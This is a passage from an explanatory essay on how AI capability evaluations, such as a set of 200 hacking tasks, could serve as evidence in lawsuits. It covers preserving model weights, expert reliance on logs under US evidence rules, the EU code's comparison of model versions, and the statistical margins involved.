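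A random sample might be enough. If the opposing expert inspects 50 of the 200 hacking tasks and finds no flaws, the 95% upper confidence limit is ten flawed tasks among all 200. The inspection checks the quality of the tasks but not whether they represent real attacks.

A developer may withdraw a model before anyone sues. Signatories of the EU code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after releasing a model, but nobody could rerun the model from that description. In US federal court, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. If that information is lost and can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to cure the harm under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, though the harshest penalties require an intent to deprive the other side of the information. A judge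 could reasonably apply this duty to a model's weights, and perhaps to the software that runs them, but this is an inference.

If only the logs survive, an expert can still use them. Rule 703 of the evidence rules allows experts to rely on inadmissible data if others in the field would reasonably rely on data of that kind. The expert could grade the old outputs again and recalculate the errors from tasks, runs and grading, but nobody could test new wordings or a better setup. In the hacking example, the expert would have to keep the assumed figure for wording, which accounts for 43% of the variance.

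A party might instead test a newer version and argue that the old one was similar. In a related procedure, the EU code lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if it scores no higher on suitable short tests and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. This procedure supports the claim that a model is *no more* dangerous than another, but a plaintiff who tests the newer version and says the old one was *just as* dangerous needs evidence that the old version was at least as capable.

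Results from the same tasks would help, if the old logs contain them. Suppose both versions scored 30% on the 200 hacking tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. The 95% margin for the difference would be 8.3 points before counting grading errors, so the old version could have been noticeably weaker or stronger on tasks of this kind. The scores also would not measure the safeguards. The expert would have to compare those separately, because the developer may have changed them between versions.
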